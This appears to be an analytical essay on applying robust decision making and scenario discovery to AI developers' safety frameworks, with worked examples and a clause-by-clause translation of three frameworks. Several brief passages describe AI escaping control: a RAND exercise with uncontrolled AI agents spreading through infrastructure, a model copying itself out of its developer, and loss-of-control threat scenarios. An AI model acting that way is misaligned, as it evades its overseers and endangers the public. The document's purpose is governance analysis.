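# Stress-testing AI safety frameworks with exploratory modeling and scenario discovery

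## Safety frameworks, deep uncertainty and the idea of a policy stress test

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for testing plans whose success depends on an unpredictable future. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed it from the 1990s onward. An analyst runs a computer model of a plan hundreds or thousands of times, each time under different assumptions, then looks for the conditions that distinguish the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it works. For a safety framework, failure means that a dangerous capability exists before the safeguard against it works.

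### The parts of a framework

Frameworks differ in wording but have much the same parts. A capability level describes something a model might be able to do that would call for more protection, such as giving an untrained person real help toward a biological weapon. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level or is close to it. The trigger is the test result or judgment that makes a safeguard or a halt compulsory. Safeguards limit the harm a capable model can do, and include misuse filters, access limits, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The halt clause stops training or deployment while a required safeguard is missing. A framework may also contain a waiver condition, which states a circumstance, such as a rival's lead, in which the halt clause does not apply.

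Parents of a small child follow a similar scheme, usually without writing it down. The capability level is climbing the stairs. The evaluation is checking, every weekend or so, what the child does in front of a low step. The trigger is the first knee on the step, which obliges the parents to put up a stair gate, the safeguard. The halt clause is that nobody leaves the child alone in the hall until the gate is up. A waiver condition would be an exception to that rule, such as leaving the child to answer the phone.

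Suppose a developer sets its trigger at a warning sign that it expects to see six months before the dangerous capability itself, and needs five months to build the safeguard. If the forecast is right, the developer has a month to spare. If capability grows twice as fast, the six months shrink to three, and the capability exists for two months without its safeguard. If the developer also tests only once a quarter and just misses the warning sign, this exposure time grows to five months. Without a halt, exposure time is max(0, *g* + *b* − *c*), where *c* is the date the capability arrives, *g* is the date the trigger fires and *b* is the time it takes to build the safeguard. A halt clause would close both gaps unless a waiver condition switches it off. If the capability comes before the warning sign, or arrives together with it in a single new model, the trigger gives no lead time.

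The developer has some control over *b* and a good deal over *g*. Nobody knows *c*, and experts disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, in what order, and how abruptly.

### Deep uncertainty

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the driving forces relate to one another, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or the value of the possible outcomes. Roulette involves only ordinary uncertainty, because nobody knows where the ball will land but everybody agrees on how the wheel works and what the odds are.

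AI presents all of these problems. One engineer may expect a dangerous skill to grow smoothly with the computing power used in training, while a colleague expects it to appear within one generation of models. Two people who both expect smooth growth may still disagree by a factor of two or more about how long a measure of the capability takes to double. There is also no agreement on how many weeks of delay to a useful product would be worth accepting to avoid one week of exposure.

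Later writers have widened the definition. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* cites a version that includes disagreement over the system's boundaries and decisions made over time as people interact with the system. The second addition suits AI, where one developer's release changes what its rivals do next. *AI under great uncertainty*, a paper on public policy, describes much the same kind of uncertainty in decisions about AI policy and suggests methods that let a policy adapt as events unfold.

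*Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* warns that under deep uncertainty, probabilities can hide ignorance instead of clarifying it. For example, a single probability that some capability arrives next year may average the estimates of people with incompatible views of how capability grows, and it may not match what any of them believes.

### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

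In most quantitative planning, the planners agree on a best forecast, then choose whatever does best if the forecast is right. RAND's researchers call this predict-then-act. It works well when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways it goes wrong otherwise. The parties may argue over the projections and never get to the decision, or they may settle on a projection and choose a plan that fails when events depart from it.

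RDM reverses the order: the analyst starts with an already proposed plan and asks what conditions would make it fail. People who will never agree on a forecast can sometimes agree on those conditions and on what to do about them. Specialists therefore also call this an "agree-on-decisions" approach, as opposed to one that requires everyone to agree on assumptions first.

The debate in the US Congress over renewing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act shows how much a policy analysis can depend on one assumption. Insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress passed the act in 2002 so that the government would back insurers against very large losses. When the act came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing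 to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts instead varied this compensation from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran their model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. The share that Congress would pay and the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion affected the result most. The act saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and Lempert and colleagues conclude that the two agencies would have reached a different answer if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

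This is RAND's account of its own success, so its claim that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate deserves some caution. Even if that claim is overstated, the official estimate still depended on a guess about how a later Congress would behave. A safety framework contains the same kind of guess, that a later management will obey the halt clause when obeying it is expensive.

Planners are slow to give up single projections, even in fields that have discussed deep uncertainty for decades. *Lost in Projection* found that only two of the climate risk assessments it reviewed (8.3 percent) carried deep uncertainty through to decisions. One was Gibraltar's, whose planners started from the territory's vulnerability rather than the impacts expected under a single emissions scenario.

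### What a model that cannot predict is good for

An obvious objection to exploratory modeling is that if nobody can predict the future, a computer model cannot either, and a thousand runs of a bad model give a thousand bad answers. RAND's staff had this argument in the early 1980s, when the institute was investing heavily in combat simulations. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail a few days later. Everyone knew which forces would meet, and there were about two months for the analysis. Colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modelers to predict how the conflict would go. The modelers declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

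Steven Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, worked out an answer over the following decade. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a note for the US Army, Bankes (1992) observes that some enormous models have been great successes, including digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions. Experiments can check these models, but nobody can stage World War III several times to test a combat model. Adding detail to a combat model makes it look more realistic without making it more reliable. Bankes illustrates this with a satirical tale of a combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code and collapses under its own weight, after which work begins on its successor.

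A year later, Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published in *Operations Research*, gave the distinction its lasting form. A consolidative model combines the known facts and is then used as a substitute for the real system. Exploratory modeling is a series of computational experiments, each showing how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were correct.

A forecast needs a consolidative model, but exploratory runs can be enough to expose a weak plan. A claim that a plan will work covers every plausible future, so one plausible future in which the plan fails refutes it. The example of the six-month warning sign is a very small exploratory model. It shows that if the pace doubles, the six-month lead shrinks to three months, which is too short for a five-month building time unless a halt covers the gap. The model does not predict when a dangerous capability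 will arrive, and anyone can check its arithmetic. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through the details of an argument but gives them no reason to accept it.

The difficulty is deciding which scenarios are plausible. Given enough freedom with the inputs, an analyst can break any plan, and a failure that requires ten unlikely events at once is weak evidence against it. Bankes accepts that the relevance of a model's results has to be argued outside the model. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) goes further, arguing that when nobody can validate the model, analysts need to validate the research strategy, including which models they explore and how they sample among them. *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems* (Bankes, 2002) adds that some systems are so complex that no simpler model can predict their behavior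 in detail, which is a reason to expect the difficulty to last. Developers, rivals and regulators seem to form such a system because they keep reacting to one another.

### The RDM cycle

Lempert, Popper and Bankes built a decision procedure around exploratory modeling. It repeats five steps: frame the decision, simulate the plan across many futures, find its vulnerabilities, weigh the tradeoffs and revise the plan. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California, one of the cases in the 2013 summary, went through the whole cycle. In 2005 the agency adopted a long-range plan to raise groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, but the plan did not account for climate change. Two years later RAND helped the agency test it.

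**Framing.** The people with a stake in the decision say what they want, what they could do and what they are unsure of. They do not have to agree on a forecast. RAND's analysts sort the answers under four letters, XLRM, which Lempert and colleagues describe as a kind of intellectual bookkeeping. For a safety framework the entries might look like this:

| Letter | Meaning | For a safety framework |
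|---|---|---|
| X | Exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the decision makers' control | When, in what order and how abruptly capabilities arrive; how much evaluations miss; what rivals do |
| L | Policy levers: the actions open to the decision makers | Where the trigger sits, how often the developer tests, when work on safeguards begins, when a halt applies |
| R | Relationships: the rules that connect levers and uncertainties to results | Rules that turn a path of growing capability into test results, triggers, safeguards and halts |
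| M | Measures: the standards by which people rank the results | Exposure time, months of halted work, the cost of safeguards built too early |

The wording of the halt clause belongs under L, since the developer wrote it, but whether a later management applies it belongs under X. The 2003 study of economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century similarly put future decision makers under X, along with their information, values and capabilities.

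**Simulating.** A future is one complete set of values for everything under X, and a run is one simulation of one plan in one future. For the water agency, RAND used 200 futures, which varied in climate, social and economic conditions, and how well the agency carried out its plan. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate behind the plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. That count depends on the range of assumptions the analysts chose to try, so it does not mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failure.

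The agency needed to know in which futures its plan would do badly. Scenario discovery is a statistical search through the runs for simple conditions that separate failures from successes, often using an algorithm such as PRIM. In the water study, three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, and only in combination: precipitation at least 10 percent lower, a drop of at least 3 percent in the rain that seeps into the aquifers, and larger than expected climate effects on imported water. If all three occurred, costs would be high, but otherwise the plan should do reasonably well.

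**Weighing tradeoffs.** Analysts use RDM to look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the plan that does best in a single expected future. They often measure how a plan compares with the alternatives by its regret. The regret of plan *i* in future *j* is the best score any plan achieves in that future minus *u*(*i*, *j*), the score of plan *i*.

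There is no single correct way to add this up over all futures, and the choice can decide which framework wins. Suppose framework A leaves no exposure in 90 futures out of 100 and twelve months of exposure in the other ten, while framework B leaves one month in every future. B is better in the worst case. A has more futures with no exposure, 90 to 0, but B has more with less than two months, 100 to 90. The parties do better to agree on the criterion while framing the problem, before they know which framework it will favor.

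When the water agency revised its plan, the most effective single change was to make it adaptive. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown past a set threshold. With the same near-term actions as before, this reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency finally chose a version with additional recycling and storage, which reduced them to 25. A package with every enhancement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was harder to carry out.

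Like the five-yearly groundwater check, a safety framework pairs triggers with compulsory responses, which is the form RDM analysts tend to recommend. A particular trigger may still be badly chosen. A check every five years may suit groundwater, but a safety framework with the wrong interval or threshold could miss a capability entirely.

In the 2003 study, too, no fixed strategy proved robust. Lempert and colleagues then considered near-term milestones for emissions, followed by a "Safety Valve" strategy that let decision makers relax the milestone. This looks similar to a waiver condition in a safety framework. The similarity is a reason to simulate the framework with and without a waiver before deciding whether to include one, though many readers will see a waiver as a plain weakness and may be right. Safety Valve also performed poorly in some futures, and the study discusses the remaining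 risks separately.

### Assumptions that carry the plan

RDM starts from a written plan and looks for what would make it fail. It took this practice from assumption-based planning, an older RAND method that began in military planning. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* explains the method with a plan for a dinner date on a restaurant patio, which assumes that the guest is free, a table is available, the evening is dry and the car will start. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan fails without it, and vulnerable if events could plausibly overturn it. The assumption that the guest is free is always load-bearing, but it is more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday, when it is probably safe.

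For the assumptions that are both, Dewar has the planner prepare three things. Signposts are events or thresholds that warn that an assumption may fail, such as a forecast of rain. Shaping actions make the assumption more likely to hold, such as making a reservation. Hedging actions prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbor today whether the car will be free on Friday.

A safety framework has several load-bearing assumptions that are easy to find, and all of them look vulnerable. The evaluation must come close to showing what the model can do. The time between trigger and capability must be longer than the time it takes to build the safeguard. Management must halt when the clause requires it. Better testing methods would be a shaping action for the evaluation, and building a safeguard before any trigger fires would be a hedge against a short warning. The trigger itself is a signpost,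 but it depends on the accuracy of the evaluation, which is one of the assumptions it should help to guard. A test that understates a model's abilities also delays the trigger.

Dewar is more worried about assumptions that nobody has written down. Outsiders can catch some of these by reading plans carefully. He recalls a manufacturing company whose plans seemed to assume that the economic boom of the late 1990s would continue. The head of planning was surprised when consultants pointed this out late in 2000, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative.

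Combinations of conditions are harder to catch by reading, and here simulation adds something to the older method. None of the water agency's three conditions was enough to make its plan fail alone, so a reviewer who considered them one at a time could have passed them all. The same can happen with the developer and its six-month warning sign. If everything else goes as planned, neither a doubled pace nor a missed quarterly test leaves any exposure, because the halt clause covers the gap, and a waiver does no harm while the safeguard is on schedule. When all three happen together, they leave five months of exposure.

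## When such a test is worth running, and what has been tried for AI policy

Building a simulation of a safety framework takes time, and someone has to defend every assumption in it. Developers and governments have easier ways to examine a plan, each suited to a different question. The developer in the earlier example expects its trigger to fire six months before a dangerous capability arrives and needs five months to build the safeguard.

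| Method | What the developer could learn from it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probability forecast | How likely the capability is to arrive by a given date | Forecasters, and a question that events will settle |
| Quantitative risk model | How much harm to expect from a path to disaster, and whether that is tolerable | A full causal chain with a probability for each step |
| Tabletop exercise | What managers or officials would do when the trigger fires, and what they would wish they had prepared | Experienced players, a facilitator and a couple of hours |
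| Scenario scrutiny | Whether anyone can write a believable story in which the framework works | A writer who follows every actor's incentives |
| Robust decision making | Which combinations of conditions make the framework fail | A framework written as rules, a model, and ranges for the uncertain inputs |

### Probability forecasts

A good forecast would help a developer decide when to start work on a safeguard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several independent methods now point to earlier dates for AGI than before, and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed. The report treats this as a reason for serious contingency planning. It also concludes that experts disagree for substantive reasons and may keep disagreeing until events settle the question, so a developer that waits for consensus before choosing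 a trigger may wait too long.

Even if every expert agreed on a 30 percent chance that the capability will arrive within a year, the developer still would not know whether its framework works, because exposure time depends on the interval between the warning sign and the capability, not on the calendar date. A capability that arrives in four years, but only two months after its warning sign, leaves three months of exposure if nobody halts the work, while one that arrives next spring with the full six months of warning leaves none.

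*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a British example of a plan that failed although the forecast was nearly right. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, but the preparations had not allowed for a new virus that people without symptoms could spread. The country's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that assessors consider rarer than once in 100,000 years. Under such a rule, someone has to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event before anyone will plan for it.

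Forecasts are still useful to an analyst who runs simulations, because the earliest and latest dates from credible forecasters are a sensible first guess at the range to explore.

### Risk models

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation then gives the likelihood and severity of each path. For a stolen AI model, the steps might be that the model becomes good at hacking, thieves copy its weights, they target a power company, the company's defenses fail, and a city loses electricity.

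A completed model of this kind gives a regulator an estimate of risk to compare with a limit, which RDM does not. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine such estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They sketch a similar arrangement for AI, in which regulators require developers to model risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

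AI risk modeling is still some way from this. Most public estimates only measure what models can do, which Touzet and colleagues regard as an input to a risk model, not its output. Published scenarios tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Researchers who quantify these risks also tend to neglect how the probability of one event depends on others.

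That last omission could matter a great deal for a safety framework. Suppose a framework fails only if the capability grows unusually fast, the evaluation misses it, and management waives the halt, and each of these has a 10 percent chance. If they are independent, all three happen in one case out of a thousand. But fast growth may also make evaluations out of date and put management under pressure from rivals. If the three always occurred together, the chance of failure would be one in ten, a hundred times higher, even though each individual estimate stayed the same.

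Touzet and colleagues object that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. They have a point, since a developer cannot pay for protection against everything that might go wrong. RDM analysts usually respond by calculating a break-even probability at the end. Suppose a repair costs the developer as much as one month of exposure would, and saves five months of exposure when the conditions for failure hold. The repair is then worth making if those conditions have more than a 20 percent chance of occurring. Two people who put the chance at 30 and 70 percent can both support it. If one of them puts it at 5 percent, they at least know they need to settle whether the chance is above 20 percent.

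It is hard to tell which method a study used from the number of runs alone. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reports 12,000 runs of a simulation that compares four ways of governing AI agents at three imaginary healthcare organizations. Each combination was run 1,000 times, with random events that follow probabilities the modelers set. Repeating the runs averages out luck, but to learn what happens if the probabilities are wrong, an analyst has to vary them too.

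### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision makers in an invented crisis. *WhatIf* (2026), which presents software for exploring policy through simulation, notes that such exercises remain a primary tool for rehearsing crises and clarifying who does what.

RAND has run a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players took the parts of senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the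 world's digital infrastructure.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, so they put great weight on quickly finding out who was behind an attack. They also wanted a detailed response plan and thought the United States had not done the work needed to write one.

A programmer could not have learned this from a simulation, because they would first have had to decide how the officials respond. Simulating a waiver condition in a safety framework has the same limitation. An exercise could present a company's executives with an alarming test result, an unfinished safeguard and a rival's imminent launch, and see whether anyone tries to use the waiver. Their behavior would be weak evidence about a real crisis, but probably better than an analyst's guess.

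Four runs of one scenario cannot show how widely a policy works, and Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policies to a later analysis of more runs. Covering many futures this way would be slow. Six uncertain factors with three possible values each give 729 combinations. At two hours per run, covering them all would occupy at least ten senior people for about 36 working weeks.

### Scenario scrutiny

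Another check takes less work because it needs only a writer. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a policy proposal to write down a plausible future, step by step, in which the policy makes the world better. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks many proposals fail this test. Some turn out to be slogans. For example, a person who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find they have no idea what it would look like in practice. Other proposals work only if somebody ignores their own interests, such as a country that signs an agreement to slow down and never looks for a way out.

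The group found a weakness in its own plans while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI reaches a certain level of programming skill. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that the other side was complying, and much of that technology did not exist. The group revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash program to develop it, and this also changed the group's policy priorities.

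A safety framework would benefit from the same treatment. The writer would have to decide who reads the test result, who orders the halt, what the rival does in the third week, and how anyone knows when the halt is over. If the framework doesn't cover one of these, the writer will be unable to continue the story past that point.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing scenarios as stories has drawbacks. A story follows one path, and readers may argue about details that do not matter. The writer may become more confident without becoming less confused, or become too attached to one version of the future. The group treats a believable story as a minimum that proposals should meet, and says that a policy also needs to work in many other plausible worlds. Writing several stories helps, but each contains only the combinations of events that its writer thought of, whereas simulation can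 also try others.

### When simulation adds something

With one uncertain input, the developer can find the breaking point by hand. If capability grows *p* times as fast as expected, six months of warning shrink to 6/*p* months, which is less than the five-month building time once *p* is above 1.2. Suppose the evaluation also comes *d* months late. Without a halt, exposure time is max(0, 5 + *d* − 6/*p*), and the developer can still draw the boundary where exposure begins as a line on a graph. At the expected pace, a delay of up to one month causes no exposure, but at 1.2 times that pace any delay does.

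The graph is not enough when several inputs affect one another. The elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what its evaluation shows, may be wider for some skills than for others. The time needed to build a safeguard may depend on whether the engineers are busy with another one. Management's decision to invoke the waiver may depend on a rival's progress, which depends on the same pace of capability growth. A simulation can search far more combinations of these inputs than a person can.

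Another reason to simulate is that people disagree about the probabilities. A risk model's result depends on those probabilities, so anyone who disputes them can also dispute the result. If everyone accepts the same probabilities, a risk model is usually the better choice, because it can estimate the expected harm as well as show how a plan might fail.

Simulation also requires a policy that can be written as rules. For example, a computer can apply a rule that a model scoring above a certain level on a test can't be released until a filter is working. If the policy is only a promise that leadership will take appropriate measures, the analyst has to decide what leadership would do, and the result depends partly on that decision.

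*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) shows how to look for such gaps by reading, without simulation. The method tests all of a university's applicable governance documents, as they stand, against a family of related cases in which the AI becomes increasingly capable. It records the first plausible level of capability at which the documents fail to give a complete response, and why they fail. It does not predict which systems universities will adopt. If a framework fails this kind of reading, its drafters should probably revise it before anyone models it in code.

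Even when these considerations favor simulation, the framework's owners have to be willing to use the result. *WhatIf* notes that planners have often not adopted software for deep uncertainty because it does not match how experts reason in practice. Time also matters, because some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many preparations may not be ready on such short timelines. A developer revising its framework next month would get more from a crude model built in a week than from a careful one that takes a year.

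### Automation policy in thousands of futures

Calls for this kind of work are easier to find than examples of it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes simulation as one of the most underused tools in AI governance, valuable for revealing unintended consequences and how people adapt to a rule. The economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined how AI might affect the US federal budget under a set of long-term scenarios and concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable.

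The closest completed application to AI policy concerns economic growth. In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) asks how a government could use automation to maintain or speed up growth while limiting inequality, when competition between the United States and China may push AI into the economy faster than anyone can write policy for it. The economic model has two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces human labor, as when software takes over a clerk's work. Vertical automation improves work that machines already do, for example by making a robot faster.

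Sytsma simulated 81 policy packages, each a different combination of incentives and disincentives for automation, across thousands of scenarios. The scenarios differed in the rate of automation, the improvement in productivity, and how strongly production tasks complement one another. When tasks are strongly complementary, a large improvement in one raises output only a little unless the others improve too.

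The study scored each package on annual growth in income and in inequality, regret, and robustness. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios. As in the water agency's study, this is the share of simulated scenarios in which a package achieved those outcomes, not its chance of success in the real world.

All the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Several approaches could achieve moderate growth, but fewer worked as the targets rose, and transformative growth required increasingly specific technology and policy. Whether a government should strongly encourage horizontal automation or hold it back somewhat depended mainly on how difficult new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself.

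A developer would want results in the same form. For example, a study might find that every good version of a framework starts work on the safeguard early, so the developer would know to start now. It might also find that the best testing interval depends on how abruptly capabilities arrive, so the developer would know to watch for that. Both findings are hypothetical, since Sytsma's model contains no evaluations, triggers or halts.

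A second RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), uses a technique close to scenario discovery. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can do tasks at least as well as people and copy themselves. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's. The median difference was 2.6 points, which suggests that some extreme runs pulled up the average. Sytsma then used a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the runs into groups according to their inputs, to find what drove the difference. The most important inputs were the rate at which computing power converts into AI agents and the rate of investment in computing.

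This model is based on established theories of economic growth, but nobody has a comparable theory of how dangerous capabilities arrive. Agent World also assumes that people have solved the problems of AI safety and alignment, so the study cannot test policies meant to solve them.

### Rating what governments could do in a crisis

The study by Mengesha and colleagues is more directly about safety, but its method is further from simulation. They look for things a government should be able to do in any AI crisis. They call these "capabilities", meaning the capabilities of governments rather than of AI models. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system.

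The scenarios cover four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, the team chose three yes-or-no questions for each threat and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intends the outcome, whether access to the AI is concentrated in few hands, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The US government's National Planning Scenarios were a cautionary example for the team, because 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from them.

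The raters then considered each capability in each scenario. They first applied three gates, each with a yes or no answer:

- **Applicable:** the capability meets a need that the scenario creates.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
- **Necessary:** the response fails without it, because there is no realistic substitute.

Two three-point scales followed the gates, one for how much the capability would help and the other for its side effects. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, for instance, it would look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious damage.

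Most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilizing institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under this rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32 percent. If the agreement among the other rules holds up, a government could start some preparations before deciding how much risk to accept.

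That condition is far from certain, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves instead of consulting a large panel of experts. They describe the collection of ratings as arguably underpowered and say they do not hold the results strongly. A full table of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 combinations, each of which should have several raters.

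This method does not use simulation. A rater judges each combination separately, so the table cannot show how a late warning leads to a rushed response or how a rival reacts to a halt. The method also does not specify when a government should act, although a safety framework depends on such triggers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that if all scenarios count equally, the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden set of weights. RDM has the same problem when, for example, half the simulated futures happen to have fast capability growth.

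### Proposals for developers' frameworks

No published study appears to have applied a full RDM analysis to a developer's safety framework, although the idea is not new. Reddel's *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and explains how simulation can help them find policies that hold up when people have several objectives. The series is a tutorial that encourages researchers to use these methods, and it does not include a finished model of a developer's policy.

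In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers have set clear internal triggers, but that their policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed. In Mengesha's view, the policies control one company's decisions well but adapt poorly to events outside it. They also treat each hazard separately, so they have no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of the company and then fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Mengesha presents RDM as an alternative way of thinking, but does not run it on any of the policies.

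Part of this assessment is already out of date. Mengesha credited the frameworks with firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment when safeguards are missing. By August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had noted that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. A simulation that treated the halt as certain would have needed correcting within months.

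Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. To discourage empty promises, companies might post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when the conditions in their own plans are met.

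In support, Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players are unsure how much is needed to avoid it, cooperation collapses because each expects the others to hold back, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Developers who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, and cannot see one another's plans, may be in much the same position.

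The registry would also make simulation easier. An analyst who models several developers now has to guess how each would respond to a rival's release or an alarming test result, and the filed plans would replace some of those guesses with written rules. Getting companies to file the plans may be harder. Mengesha expects firms to resist triggers that expose their trade-offs and limit their managers' discretion, because vagueness helps them deal with regulators and competitors.

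## Turning a written safety framework into rules a simulation can run

A drafter can promise that the company will act promptly, but a programmer has to enter a number of days. To turn a framework into code, an analyst goes through it clause by clause and asks what the developer measures, how often, at what level the trigger fires, who decides, which safeguard follows, by when, and what happens if the safeguard is missing. The answers fit into one rule:

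> If [measure] reaches [level] on [test date] and [decision maker] agrees, [safeguard] must work by [deadline]. Otherwise [halt], unless [waiver condition].

An empty slot is already a useful result, because it marks a point where managers would have to improvise.

### The texts to translate

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A programmer can easily code this as a rule that stops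 training and deployment when the required safeguards are missing.

Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Its reason, given in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026), is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still commits to delaying its work in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors, and it remains free to pause at any other time.

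The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 15, tracks three areas of dangerous capability and sets two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by mid-November.

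OpenAI's practice had changed since the 2025 text. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on November 18, 2026, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. It also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. An analyst should code the 2025 text and the 2026 practice as two frameworks, because a blend would be a policy that OpenAI never had.

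The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. Its early warning tests have an alert threshold, meant to trigger if the model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Of the three frameworks, this one most closely resembles the developer with the six-month warning sign.

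### Clause by clause

In the table, "codable" means a programmer can enter the clause nearly as written. "Assumption" means the analyst has to supply a number or definition, and "judgment" means the simulation needs a rule for how people would decide.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer measure? | Assumption: help with chemical or biological weapons, capacity for sabotage, automation of research | Assumption: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities | Assumption: skills useful for serious misuse, automation of AI research, deceptive reasoning |
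| How often? | Codable: a Risk Report every three to six months. Judgment: extra analyses for significantly riskier models | Assumption: before release, with more reviews in later practice | Assumption: regularly |
| At what level does the trigger fire? | Judgment: "significantly help" for weapons, a doubled pace of progress for research | Judgment: written descriptions of High and Critical | Assumption: an alert threshold on tests, followed by an expert assessment |
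| Who decides? | Codable: the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Codable: company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Assumption: internal governance bodies |
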